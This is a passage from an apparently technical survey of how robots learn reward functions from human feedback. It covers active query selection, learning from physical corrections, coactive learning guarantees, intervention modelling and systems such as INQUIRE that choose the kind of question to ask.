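ActiveVaR was faster than ARC, but on 8-by-8 grids with 48 features it learned less from each critique and was only a little better than random queries. Brown and colleagues suspect that random queries did well because almost every part of those grids was informative. They built another grid with few features and rewards, where starting in the right place mattered more, and ActiveVaR's advantage over random queries was much larger there. In a similar test with demonstrations, random querying needed 3.45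 times as many queries as ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case loss close to zero.

One weakness of ActiveVaR is that it looks at where a loss begins, which may not be where the mistake happens. Bajgar and colleagues give an example with two choices in a row, where the robot doesn't know the right action for either. The first choice is worth plus or minus 2 points and the second plus or minus 10. The total risk is highest at the start, so ActiveVaR asks about the first choice. If later rewards are barely discounted, that answer lowers the expected loss from about 11 to 10, while an answer about the second choice would lower it to 1. The example uses questions about single actions. This would be less of a problem with critiques, because the trajectory continues into the second choice.

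The paper's own method, PAC-EIG, combines the two approaches. It counts only information about whether the robot's current action in each state is right, nearly right or wrong. On a 10-by-10 grid with two possible starting points, a version that gave more weight to states the robot often visits reached zero loss within 50 queries, outperforming both ActiveVaR and plain information gain about the reward. When the robot could start anywhere on an 8-by-8 grid, all three did about equally well, so extra computation brought little benefit when every state mattered.

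Bajgar and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how many demonstrations PAC-EIG needs when the teacher is noisy, which they describe as the first such guarantee. The bound is far too loose to use for planning. It is roughly 600 billion demonstrations for an 8-by-8 grid with four moves, β = 4, a discount of 0.9 and a 90% chance of losing no more than 0.1.

### Questions that people can answer

People often answer incorrectly when they can't tell which answer is right. Bıyık and colleagues showed that volume removal, a popular way of choosing comparisons, does nothing to avoid such questions. It picks the question whose answer should eliminate the most hypotheses, which in practice is one where the learner considers both answers equally likely. A robot learning how fast to move, somewhere between 0 and 10 metres per second, may ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better.

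The extreme case is a comparison of a path with itself. If the cup robot shows path A twice, the teacher will pick each copy half the time. If it shows A and C, the learner also predicts an even split, because H1 favours A, H3 favours C and H2 rates them equally. Volume removal gives both questions its highest score. The information gain is zero for the first and 0.48 bits for the second. The difference comes entirely from the teacher's uncertainty, so a learner that maximises information gain avoids many hard questions without a separate measure of difficulty.

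This study tested the idea on people, unlike the studies of ARC and ActiveVaR. Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tossed objects into baskets, and twelve answered questions about a real robot arm. Each person got 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which was which. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they were also significantly less likely to say they couldn't tell the options apart, and they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from their answers to the information-gain questions.

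The researchers used comparisons in these studies and did not check whether the same holds for critiques. The formula applies to any kind of answer, but it estimates the teacher's uncertainty with the same noise model the learner uses to interpret answers. If people find a trajectory hard to judge because it is long or unfamiliar, the formula will not account for that difficulty. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is limited by how well it models the person.

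Information gain isn't always the most efficient criterion for choosing queries. In the simulations of *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a learner needed 958 random queries to reduce its preference errors to 10%, compared with 563 chosen by information gain and 413 chosen by another criterion, Boundary Lookahead. Noisier answers raised all three totals but increased the relative advantage of chosen queries over random ones.

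### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues also provide a stopping rule. The designer gives each question a penalty, which might represent the teacher's time, and the learner subtracts it from the expected information gain. The learner stops when the result is negative for every remaining question. ActiveVaR instead stops once the value at risk is below a threshold in every starting state.

The two rules can disagree. The table shows the position after one critique of path A, with β = 1.

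| Label on path A | Best next question | Its expected gain | Path the robot would take | 95% value at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | A again | 0.16 bits | A | 1 point |
| Bad | C | 0.25 bits | C | 3 points |

If a question must be expected to provide more than 0.2 bits to be worth asking, the first rule stops after "good" and continues after "bad". If the robot must not risk losing more than half a point, the second rule continues in both cases. The first rule considers only whether another question is worth the teacher's time, so it can stop while the robot still has a fair chance of being wrong. The second continues until the robot is ready to act, which could take a great many answers. Asking about A again is the best option after "good" only because the model treats a repeated answer as new evidence, whereas a real person would probably repeat the first answer.

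Bıyık and colleagues' proof that their rule is optimal relies on a question never being worth more later than it is now. This holds for a list of questions fixed in advance, but when the learner waits for each answer before choosing the next question, a question can occasionally gain value. For example, after the teacher answers "bad" on path A, the value of a critique of B rises from 0.068 to 0.072 bits. The increase is negligible here, but such increases mean the rule could sometimes stop too early. The designer also has to decide how many bits a minute of the teacher's time is worth. Bıyık and colleagues tuned this number on 100 simulated users before testing the rule on 100 others.

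A performance threshold is easier to set, because Brown and colleagues express it as a percentage of the best possible reward. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops this rule for demonstrations and tests it with users. The robots reached the performance users had asked for without needing too many demonstrations or perfect ones.

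### When current beliefs are a poor guide

All these methods choose questions using the learner's current posterior, so if earlier teaching has made the learner confident about something false, they are unlikely to ask about it. To address this, Merker and colleagues' robot first identifies the features that a person's demonstrations taught badly, then resets its beliefs about the weights of those features to complete uncertainty. Ordinary information gain then directs the questions to those features. In simulation, the robot's behaviour after five comparisons scored 13% higher on average than with the standard method.

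Their robot can also tell the person which feature to concentrate on. In a study with 12 people, both the reset and the explanations improved the learned rewards, and the explanations made the questions easier to answer. The researchers told the robot which feature the demonstrations had neglected, so the study didn't test whether the robot could identify it on its own. Explanations can also be too narrow. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others.

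ARC has a related blind spot. Every trajectory it shows is the best behaviour under some reward that it still considers plausible, so it has no way to ask about behaviour that none of those rewards would recommend. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, invent trajectories instead. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a model of how the environment works. It then uses the model to construct four kinds of trajectory:

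- ones that an ensemble of reward models disagrees about
- ones with a very high predicted reward, to expose behaviour that the learner wrongly thinks is good
- ones with a very low predicted reward, to collect examples of danger
- ones unlike anything the teacher has labelled so far

The teacher labels each step good, unsafe or neutral. In one test, a simulated robot trained in the corner of a map furthest from a trap and then had to start near it. Learners that could only query the teacher about behaviour they had tried during training never learned about the trap, and they failed 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position without having to visit the trap, and it never entered an unsafe position.

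A person may not be able to make sense of invented behaviour, the same problem that led Cui and Niekum to reject greedy trajectories. ReQueST has a setting that controls how realistic the trajectories must be. It worked on the navigation task only with unrealistic trajectories, but worked best on a car-racing game with trajectories that the car could really have driven. Simulated users labelled all of them, so these results don't reflect any difficulty that people would have with strange behaviour.

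The learner can also choose the environment. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) gave a learner 100 random mazes and let it pick where a simulated expert would demonstrate next. With 20 demonstrations, it did as well across all the mazes as a learner that took them in turn did with 100. It often picked mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that none of the cells it could reach was better than any other. Choosing between environments made no difference when they all revealed the same things about the reward.

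## How a correction becomes evidence about the reward

A critique of path A leaves the robot to work out what would have been better. If the person instead pushes the arm away from the laptop until it follows path B, the robot has a better path to compare with A. Path B is one unit longer and two units lower in closeness to the laptop, so the person presumably gives closeness more weight than the robot currently does.

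### Moving the weights

The standard way to learn from corrections turns this reasoning into one line of arithmetic:

new weights = old weights + step size × (features of the corrected trajectory − features of the original trajectory)

If a correction increases a feature, that feature's weight goes up. In the cup example, length and closeness count against the reward, so a weight goes up when a correction decreases its feature. If the robot starts with speed-only weights (1, 0) and takes path A, and the person corrects it to B, the closeness weight rises because B is less close.

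| Step size | Weights after the correction | Path the robot takes next |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.9, 0.2) | A |
| 0.25 | (0.75, 0.5) | B |
| 1 | (0, 2) | C |

With a step size of 0.1, the person has to make the same correction three times before the robot clearly prefers B, whereas a single correction with a step size of 1 sends the robot all the way round.

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, derive this rule from a model of noisy choice, in work they first presented at conferences in 2017 and 2018. They start from the same formula as most other methods and add a penalty for the effort of pushing. An exact calculation would compare the correction with every path the person could have pushed the robot into, which takes too long while someone is holding the arm. The researchers replace this with a comparison to the original path alone. They also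 keep a single best guess at the weights instead of a full posterior. The best guess is the w that maximises

sum over corrections of (reward of corrected path − reward of original path) − (distance from w to the starting weights)² / (2 × step size)

The reward differences pull w in the direction of the feature differences, and the last term pulls it back toward the robot's starting guess. The update rule puts the weights exactly where the two balance. The step size is the variance of the robot's prior, so it reflects how far the true weights might be from that guess. Adding β to the model would multiply the step by β, so a robot that treats its teacher as more reliable would change its weights more after each correction.

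These shortcuts seem to sacrifice little reward, at least in a very small problem. In a simulation with one unknown weight, the simple rule had a normalised regret of 0.62, compared with 0.55 for a fuller solution that tracked the probability of each of two possible values for the weight. Regret is the reward lost by not knowing the true weights from the start.

### From a push to a whole path

A push lasts a moment and affects the arm at one point, but the update needs the features of a whole trajectory. Losey and colleagues bend the path smoothly, because moving only the pushed point would create a spike that nobody intended. They keep the start and end fixed, move the pushed point, and choose the path that otherwise changes the robot's velocity as little as possible. On a path with five points between its ends, pushing the middle point by 3 cm moves its neighbours by 2 cm and the next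 points by 1 cm.

The robot could adopt the bent path without learning anything about the reward. The researchers simulated this with a robot carrying coffee over a laptop. When the robot only bent its path, each push changed the path only nearby, so the simulated person had to keep pushing. When it updated its reward weights instead, it replanned the whole path after each push and avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections. The learned weights also apply when the robot encounters another laptop, before anyone has pushed it there.

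Most robots that work near people do neither. The arm gives way like a spring when someone pushes it, then returns to its planned path as soon as they let go. Losey and colleagues compared such a robot with their learning robot in a study with ten people. The arm carried a cup but held it at an angle, lifted it too high above the table or moved it over a laptop. Participants saw the path they had to teach and were asked to correct the robot with as little interaction as possible. When the robot learned, they used less force and spent less time pushing, and the cup's path was closer to the intended one (p < 0.0001 for all three).

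| Average rating out of 7 (higher is better) | Robot that springs back | Robot that learns |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little effort | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |

Participants did not find the learning robot more predictable. One said that after a hard enough push, the robot seemed to "fall into another mode". A single correction can have this effect because the robot replans everything after changing a weight.

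The study shows that learning from pushes works much better than ignoring them, but ignoring them is a fairly weak baseline. Only one weight was wrong in each task, so the robot never had to infer which feature a push was meant to correct.

### When a push changes too much

It is hard to change only one aspect of a seven-jointed arm's motion by pushing it. Someone pulling the arm down towards the table may also tilt the cup, and the basic update would treat the tilt as intentional. The person then has to undo the mistake with another correction, which may cause new mistakes.

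Losey and colleagues address this by assuming that each correction is about one feature. The robot finds the feature that changed the most and updates only that feature's weight. This requires scaling the features so that they are equally sensitive, because otherwise the feature the robot picks depends on the units. In a simulation where the person tended to accidentally pull the cup towards their body, they had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated one. When the simulated person made no mistakes, the two versions behaved identically.

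The one-feature rule can also discard information. In the correction from A to B, closeness changed the most, so a step size of 0.25 would move the weights from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5). Paths A and B then tie, whereas the full update favours B. The person deliberately accepted the extra length in this correction, but the one-feature rule ignores it.

A second study, with twelve people, had similarly mixed results. The robot carried the cup too high in one task, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle.

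| Measure | Only the height was wrong | Height and angle were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and true weights | No significant difference | One feature at a time better (p < 0.0001) |
| Final error in cup angle | One feature at a time better | One feature at a time better |
| Final error in height | One feature at a time worse (p < 0.001) | One feature at a time better (p < 0.0001) |
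| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one feature at a time | Fewer with one feature at a time |

When only the height was wrong, the rule protected the angle, which the robot already had right, but made it harder to teach the height. Participants thought the one-feature robot understood their corrections better and that they had less to undo. But they knew which version they were using, which could have influenced their ratings. They did not push for less time or with less force, so the benefit was in what the robot learned.

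Both versions treat each correction as independent of the others, which is doubtful when one push repairs the effects of an earlier one. If someone pushes the arm away from a laptop and then pulls it down because it has risen too high, the pull alone might suggest that they want the arm to stay low everywhere. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) instead has the robot reason about connected corrections together.

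### Keeping track of what is still uncertain

A single best guess at the weights doesn't show how certain each one is. Suppose a table stands next to the laptop, and the person pushes the coffee away from both. The basic update lowers the estimated reward for carrying the coffee over either one, even if the person doesn't mind it passing over the table. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, use this example to argue that the robot should track its uncertainty about each weight.

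They replace the fixed step size with the gain of a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an unknown quantity through noisy measurements. For a single weight that does not change over time, the gain is

step = uncertainty × sensitivity / (sensitivity² × uncertainty + noise)

Sensitivity is how much the features of the best path change when the weight changes, and noise is how imprecise corrections are. With sensitivity and noise both set to 1, a weight with a variance of 1 gets a step of 0.5, while one with a variance of 0.01 gets a step of about 0.01. A correction therefore changes uncertain weights much more than well-established ones. Every correction also reduces the variance, so the steps get smaller.

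If the laptop is far from the robot's path, the sensitivity and the step are both zero. The person has no reason to correct anything there, and the robot would learn nothing about laptops from a correction. The robot can use this to choose the environment in which it is corrected. In the linearised version of the filter, the variance after a correction depends on the environment but not on what the person does, so the robot can compare environments in advance without averaging over possible answers, which ARC has to do.

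Losey and O'Malley tested the method without human participants, in 48 simulated environments with different starting positions and laptop and table locations. At each turn, a simulated teacher moved only the worst point of the path towards where it should have been. This violated the filter's assumptions, but the filter still learned faster than the basic update, whose step size the researchers had matched to the filter's average gain. Choosing the environments helped most when the laptop weight was already known and the uncertainty was about the table.

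The robot can also use its remaining uncertainty after the teaching stops. It can consider weights one standard deviation above and below its estimate and plan for the worst of them. If it never learned whether it may cross the table, the robot would then go around it.

### Better than A, or the best of all paths?

The Kalman filter and the basic update use the same feature difference but rest on different assumptions about the correction. The Kalman filter models the corrected path as a noisy version of the person's ideal path, while the basic update needs only the weaker assumption that the corrected path is better than the original.

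With a full posterior, a correction has the same effect as the comparison in the first section if "B instead of A" means that B is better than A. If it means that B is the person's choice among all paths, the correction has the same effect as a demonstration of B. The last row of the table gives an intermediate reading, in which the person chooses among all paths but dislikes pushing the robot, with an assumed penalty of one point for pushing it from A to B and three for pushing it from A to C. All three rows use β = 1.

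| What the correction means | H1, speed only | H2, balanced | H3, caution only | Best path under the most probable hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is better than A | 14% | 39% | 47% | C |
| B is my choice among all paths | 24% | 53% | 24% | B |
| B is my choice, given the effort of pushing | 10% | 41% | 49% | C |

If a robot acts on its most probable hypothesis, the first reading makes it go further than the person pushed it, while the second makes it do what the person showed it. Planning for the average reward over all three hypotheses would avoid this disagreement, because B is then the best choice in every row.

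The right reading depends on why the person stopped at B. They may have wanted exactly B, or they may have wanted C but stopped because the arm was heavy or B was good enough. If the person cares only about caution, treating the correction as a choice among all paths lowers the probability of their true reward, and a high β almost rules it out. Treating the correction as a comparison keeps both balanced weights and caution alone possible, so another correction can still distinguish between them.

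Losey and colleagues include a penalty for pushing in their model, but the penalty disappears when they replace all the alternatives with the original path, leaving something close to "B is better than A". Mehta and Losey (2022) make a different compromise in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. Their robot generates slightly altered versions of the corrected path and learns to score the corrected path above them, though not necessarily above every other path.

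### A guarantee for imperfect corrections

A robot can learn to behave well even if no correction is ever the best possible one. The proof comes from research on search engines. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) describes a system that repeatedly shows a person its best guess, such as a ranked list of web pages, and receives a slightly better one. The system then updates its weights by the difference between the features of the improved version and those of its guess. Because the weights start at zero, the step size scales them all equally and doesn't affect the system's guesses.

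The quality of a correction depends on how much of the possible improvement it makes:

gain from the correction = α × (best possible reward − reward of what the learner showed) − error

For a person who cares only about caution, correcting A to B gains two of the three available points, so α is two thirds. With balanced weights, B is the best path and α is 1. The learner does not need to know α, and the error term covers corrections that gain less than the share α, including those that make the path worse.

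After T rounds, the average regret is at most

2R‖w*‖ / (α√T) + (sum of the errors) / (αT)

where R is the greatest length a feature vector can have and ‖w*‖ is the length of the true weight vector. The proof is short:

1. The learner always shows the option that its current weights score highest, so a correction never scores higher under those weights. As a result, each update adds at most 4R² to the squared length of the weight vector, which is therefore no longer than 2R√T after T rounds.
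2. Each update also increases the product of the learned weights and the true weights by exactly the true gain from the correction.
3. This product cannot exceed the two lengths multiplied together, so the corrections gain at most 2R√T‖w*‖ in total.
4. The total gain is α times the total regret, minus the errors. Rearranging and dividing by T gives the bound.

If R and ‖w*‖ are both 1, rewards can range from −1 to 1, so a regret of 0.1 is 5% of the full range. Without errors, bringing the bound down to 0.1 takes 400 corrections when α = 1 and 1,600 when α = 0.5, so halving the quality of the corrections quadruples the number needed. Persistent errors can be worse, because more corrections don't remove their effect. If α = 0.5 and the average error stays at 0.02, the bound never falls below 0.04.

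These numbers describe the worst case, which Shivaswamy and Joachims illustrate with a problem where every round concerns a new feature, so what the learner finds out in one round never helps in later ones. After 400 rounds, the average regret is exactly 0.1, even though every correction was perfect. A robot that keeps meeting the same few features should learn much faster, as the simulated robot did when it avoided the laptop after four corrections.

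The guarantee limits the average reward lost during teaching, and that average includes rounds with nothing to correct. It does not ensure that the learned weights are close to the true ones.

*Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) derives the same update from a general method for robots that learn online, and obtains the same worst-case rate. *Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2017) extends the bound to learners that lack some of the teacher's features, which adds another error term.

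Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether people really give corrections of this kind, using records of 16 students who each answered ten questions with Google. The researchers moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the list and treated the new list as the student's correction. By other people's ratings of the pages, the new list was better than the original in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%. In most of the rest, the list had not changed. The pattern held even when the students had unknowingly received Google's top ten results in reverse order.

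*Coactive Learning* (2015), a longer account by the same researchers, describes the user as choosing the best option from a limited set, such as the pages they looked at. Similarly, the person who corrected A to B may never have thought of C, which is another reason not to treat the correction as a choice among all paths.

### What the moment of stepping in adds

So far, the robot has learned only from how the person changed its path. The person also decided to step in, at a particular moment, after letting the robot carry on until then. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model that decision as follows:

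P(person steps in) = Φ(value of what the person would do − expected value of what the robot will do − cost of stepping in)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 0.5 at zero, 0.84 at one and 0.98 at two. The middle term is what the person expects the robot to do, because they have to decide whether to step in before they see it. Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. People are more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because a mistake would matter more.

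Under this model, a person's choice not to correct the robot is also evidence about the reward. Suppose the person expects the robot to take path A but would take the best path themselves. The value gap between the two paths is zero if they care only about speed, one point if their weights are balanced, and three points if they care only about caution.

| What the person does | Cost of stepping in | H1, speed only | H2, balanced | H3, caution only |
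|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in | 1 | 10% | 31% | 60% |
| Lets the robot carry on | 1 | 62% | 37% | 2% |
| Steps in | 3 | 0.3% | 4% | 95% |
| Lets the robot carry on | 3 | 40% | 39% | 20% |

When stepping in is easy, the robot learns a lot from a person leaving it alone. When stepping in is hard, perhaps because the person is across the room, their inaction reveals little, but an intervention is strong evidence that something serious was about to go wrong. A robot that misjudges how hard it is to step in will misread both inaction and intervention, and it will also misread a person who wasn't watching.

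MILE trains a policy, not a reward function. It rewrites the values in the formula as the log probabilities of actions, then trains one neural network to act as the person would and another to represent what the person expects of the robot. In a test on a real arm, the robot had to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole. Its initial policy, trained on 120 human demonstrations, could not complete the task. After four rounds of three trajectories each, during which a person could take over at any time, it succeeded 80% of the time. Other imitation methods barely improved with the same amount of data.

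MILE also did best or tied for best on four simulated tasks, but the simulated person in those tasks stepped in according to MILE's own formula, which gave it an advantage. A study with ten people is better evidence for the formula. They took control about 30–40% of the time, and MILE predicted when they would do so better than both a neural network trained on earlier interventions and a rule that always predicted no intervention. But the formula considers only the current situation, whereas a person may wait a while to see whether the robot recovers.

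### Timing in 120 people's corrections

A much larger set of corrections allows a closer look at their timing. It comes from 120 people who each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put blocks into matching holes. The robot sometimes headed for the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one. Participants thought it was learning from them, but its paths were fixed in advance.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, used these data to test whether timing helps a robot infer where the person wants the block to go. The start of a correction shows where the person has gripped the robot and which way they are beginning to move it. Adding the time of the correction gave a better estimate of the goal than either kind of information alone, as long as the correction came within the first 90% of the robot's path. When the researchers included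 later corrections, adding timing made the estimate worse than using position and direction alone. By then, the person often gripped the arm close to the goal, so the arm's position already provided most of the information the robot needed.

Timing didn't help at the end of a correction either. People usually let go of the arm almost exactly where the block should go, so a robot that waits until then can take the release point as the goal. The benefit of timing in this task is therefore that the robot can guess the goal sooner and start helping before the person has finished pushing.

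In the same study, a predictor that used only the efficiency of the robot's path, the usual basis for noisy-choice models, was worse at forecasting interventions than one that also used features such as direction and smoothness. Surprisingly, removing the distance to the goal from the second predictor improved it. People seem to react more to whether the robot is moving as they expect than to how far it still has to go.

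Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, go on to learn a scoring function from the moments before and after an intervention. They used 876 corrections from the same 120 people, leaving out those in the last 10% of the robot's path. Each correction becomes a set of comparisons, which they construct in four ways:

- **Whole trajectory:** the corrected path is better, on average, than the rest of the path the robot had planned.
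- **Step by step:** the corrected path is better than the planned one at each of 30 matching points.
- **Steady decline:** each moment before the intervention is worse than the one before it.
- **Peak and drop:** the robot's behaviour improves up to some point and then gets worse until the person steps in.

The researchers used the resulting scores to infer the goal and to predict how many seconds remained before the person stepped in. They measured error in the inferred goal as the KL divergence from a distribution centred on the true goal. The table gives the average errors on both tasks from the stage in which the researchers chose their settings.

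| Comparisons used | Error in inferring the goal | Error in forecasting the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectory | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| Step by step | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Steady decline | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Peak and drop | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

Behavior after the intervention is most useful for inferring the goal, while behavior before it is most useful for predicting the intervention. A combination of step-by-step and steady-decline comparisons did well on both tasks, though not significantly better than the best single method on either. The combination did about as well with people whose corrections it had never seen. A version of MILE adapted to learn scores did significantly worse than the combination on both tasks, but Wang and Fitzgerald had to change MILE considerably, so this isn't a direct test of the original.

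Treating a correction as one comparison of whole trajectories ("B is better than A") was the least accurate way to infer the goal. One overall comparison can hide where the two paths differ. Splitting a correction into 30 comparisons does not make it count 30 times, because the method averages over the comparisons when it infers the goal. This avoids the overcounting problem with segment labels.

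A weighted sum of features did far worse than a neural network. With step-by-step comparisons, its error in inferring the goal was 1.574, compared with 0.073 for the network. Most of the methods in this section assume a weighted sum, which was a poor description of what people wanted, at least with these features.

Besides corrections, training also used the true goals, which the researchers knew. They adjusted the scoring function until the inferred goals matched the true ones. A robot in someone's home would not have this information.

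Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet tested whether a robot that acted on the learned scores would need fewer corrections later. They can't determine this from their data because the robot in the original study never changed its behaviour.

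## Letting the learner choose the kind of question

A robot that can interpret demonstrations, comparisons, critiques and corrections also has to decide which one to ask for. Expected information gain measures them all in bits, so the robot can compare the value of a critique of path A with that of a correction of path A. In 2020, Jeon and colleagues proposed using this measure to choose what to ask for. In the environments they tried, demonstrations were best early on, when the learner knew little about the reward, and comparisons were best later. Fitzgerald and colleagues built INQUIRE, a complete system that uses this idea to pick both the kind of question and the trajectories to show.

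### Four kinds of answer on one scale

INQUIRE treats every answer as a statement that some trajectories are acceptable and others are not.

| Answer | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of B | B | A and C |
| Comparison: B over A | B | A |
| Correction of A to B | B | A |
| Critique: A is good | A | B and C |
| Critique: A is bad | B and C | A |

The probability of an answer is then

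P(answer | w) = sum of exp(β × reward) over accepted trajectories / sum of exp(β × reward) over accepted and rejected trajectories

For a demonstration or a comparison, this is the usual noisy-choice formula. A correction has the same form as a comparison between the original path A and the corrected path B, so INQUIRE treats it as evidence that B is better than A, not that B is the best of all paths.

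Each round has five steps:

1. Sample trajectories from the robot's current position by choosing actions at random. The robot cannot choose the position.
2. Calculate exp(β × reward) for every sampled trajectory under every sampled set of weights. All four kinds of question reuse these numbers, which keeps the search affordable.
3. For each kind, calculate the expected information gain of every possible question and keep the best one.
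4. If the kinds differ in cost, divide each gain by the logarithm of the cost. Ask the question with the highest result.
5. Add the answer to all the earlier ones and refit the sampled weights.

The last step is cruder than ARC's random walk. INQUIRE starts each set of weights at a random point and moves it towards the weights that best explain all the answers so far. Fitzgerald and colleagues stop this fitting early to keep the sets spread out. INQUIRE uses that spread as its measure of uncertainty, so its estimates of information gain depend partly on when the fitting stops.

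### A correction, a comparison or a critique?

Suppose the robot with the coffee can ask for any of the four, with β = 1 and three equally likely hypotheses. Suppose also that pushing the arm takes no effort. The person can then turn any path into any other, so a correction is a choice among all three paths and gives the same information as a demonstration. The costs in the table are the ones Fitzgerald and colleagues used.

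| Best question of each kind | Expected gain | Cost | Gain per 100 units of cost | Gain / log of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0.43 bits | 20 | 2.1 | 0.14 |
| Correction | 0.43 bits | 15 | 2.8 | 0.16 |
| Comparison of A and C | 0.48 bits | 10 | 4.8 | 0.21 |
| Critique of A | 0.29 bits | 5 | 5.8 | 0.18 |

If all questions take the same effort to answer, the comparison is best. It beats even the demonstration because it leaves out B. A noisy demonstrator will sometimes choose B, and that choice gives little information about whether the person cares more about speed or caution.

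The critique gives about twice as much information per unit of cost as the correction, and also more than the comparison. But INQUIRE divides by the logarithm of the cost, which shrinks the differences in cost between questions. The critique then scores 0.18, just above the correction's 0.16 and below the comparison.

The logarithm also makes the choice depend on the units. If a correction takes 15 seconds and a critique takes 5, the learner chooses the critique. If the designer enters the same times in milliseconds, the learner chooses the correction, which scores 0.044 against 0.034 for the critique. Fitzgerald and colleagues don't explain why they use a logarithm, and dividing by the time itself would avoid the problem.

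The gains in the table come from the models in the earlier sections, and INQUIRE's formulas give different values. Callaghan (2023) explains in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* that INQUIRE compares a criticised trajectory with the average alternative, so "good" doesn't become less likely just because the learner has sampled more trajectories. This raises the gain from critiquing A to 0.33 bits. A correction that means only "better than what you showed me" gives at most 0.18 bits, which comes from correcting B.

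That last figure requires scaling the probabilities of the possible corrections so that they add up to one, a step missing from the published formula. Without it, the estimated gain from a correction would grow with the number of sampled trajectories, and INQUIRE would almost always ask for corrections. It didn't in most of the tests, so the software presumably includes the step.

### What INQUIRE asked for

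Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE on four simulated problems, with ten runs of 20 questions each. In the first, the learner had to estimate eight weights directly. This problem had no demonstrations, because demonstrating the weights would reveal the answer. The other three were a control problem with eight weights, landing a spacecraft, and placing evenly spaced toppings on the left half of a pizza.

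| Problem | Choices with equal costs | Effect of adding costs |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating weights | Corrections for the first 14 to 18 questions, then comparisons | More critiques, mainly in the middle |
| Control problem | One demonstration, then comparisons | More critiques, mainly at the start |
| Spacecraft | One demonstration, then mostly comparisons, with an occasional demonstration | More critiques throughout |
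| Pizza | One demonstration, then comparisons | More varied choices |

When every type of query was assumed to take equal effort to answer, INQUIRE often asked for corrections only where demonstrations were unavailable, and it hardly ever asked for critiques. Critiques became useful because they took less effort than the other types.

The researchers compared INQUIRE with four learners that each asked only one kind of question, and with a fixed schedule of three demonstrations followed by comparisons. They measured the area under each learning curve, which reflects both how early a learner improves and how accurate it ends up. Averaged over all the problems, INQUIRE did best on the accuracy of the weights, the quality of the resulting behaviour and the accuracy for a given total cost.

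INQUIRE's lead was clearest when the robot had to ask all 20 questions from the same position. A second demonstration from that position is likely to be almost a copy of the first, and INQUIRE could switch to another kind of question. The fixed-schedule method asked for three demonstrations before switching. However, the fixed-schedule method also chose its comparisons by volume removal, which can favour useless questions, so its weaker results aren't due to the schedule alone.

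### A perfect teacher and one value of β

The simulated teacher never made a mistake. It demonstrated the best trajectory it could find, called a trajectory good if its reward was in the top quarter, and corrected the robot by choosing the change that gained the most reward relative to its size. Fitzgerald and colleagues used β = 20 for all four kinds of answer, which they picked by trial. They suggest giving each kind its own β in future work, as the formula by Jeon and colleagues already allows.

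This could easily change which question the robot should ask. Suppose people are clumsier at pushing an arm than at judging what it did, so that β is 0.5 for corrections and 1 for critiques. A free correction in the cup example is then worth 0.15 bits, about half as much as a critique of A, even before the robot considers the effort each question takes. A robot that assumed β = 1 for both would ask for the correction.

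The costs of 20, 15, 10 and 5 are also only illustrative. Fitzgerald and colleagues did not measure how long people take to give each kind of answer, so the cost results show that INQUIRE can take costs into account, but not how much effort it would save a real teacher.

Callaghan, who also worked on INQUIRE, later tested a similar learner that chose among the same four kinds of question, with each kind assumed to take the teacher equal effort. He varied the form of the reward function used by the learner and by the simulated teacher, which gave nine pairings. In a pizza task with six features, a learner that asked only for demonstrations did at least as well as the one that chose among all four kinds in eight of the nine pairings.

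The scoring helps explain this, because Callaghan measured how closely the learner's final pizza resembled the teacher's ideal one, which a perfect teacher shows in every demonstration. Still, a learner that picks the most informative question each time should do at least as well as one that repeats a single kind, if its estimates are good. In one pairing, the learner that chose its questions averaged 0.71, compared with 0.90 for demonstrations alone.

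The choice of question also depended on what the learner assumed about the reward. A learner that only weighted the features asked mostly for demonstrations, while one that also estimated each feature's ideal value asked for a few demonstrations and then for comparisons.

Eleven people then taught two of these learners, answering ten questions for each task. Both learners did well on the pizza task. On the spacecraft task, both did worse than in simulation, and one improved quickly before getting worse again. Callaghan blames the fixed set of 2,200 trajectories that replaced the slow process of computing new ones. None of the participants taught a learner limited to one kind of question, so the study doesn't show whether letting the learner choose the kind helped.

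### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

On three of its four problems, INQUIRE's choices came close to a rule a designer could have written in advance: ask for demonstrations first, then comparisons. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) proposes that rule and argues for it mathematically. Its method, DemPref, uses the demonstrations to get a rough idea of the reward and the comparisons to settle the details.

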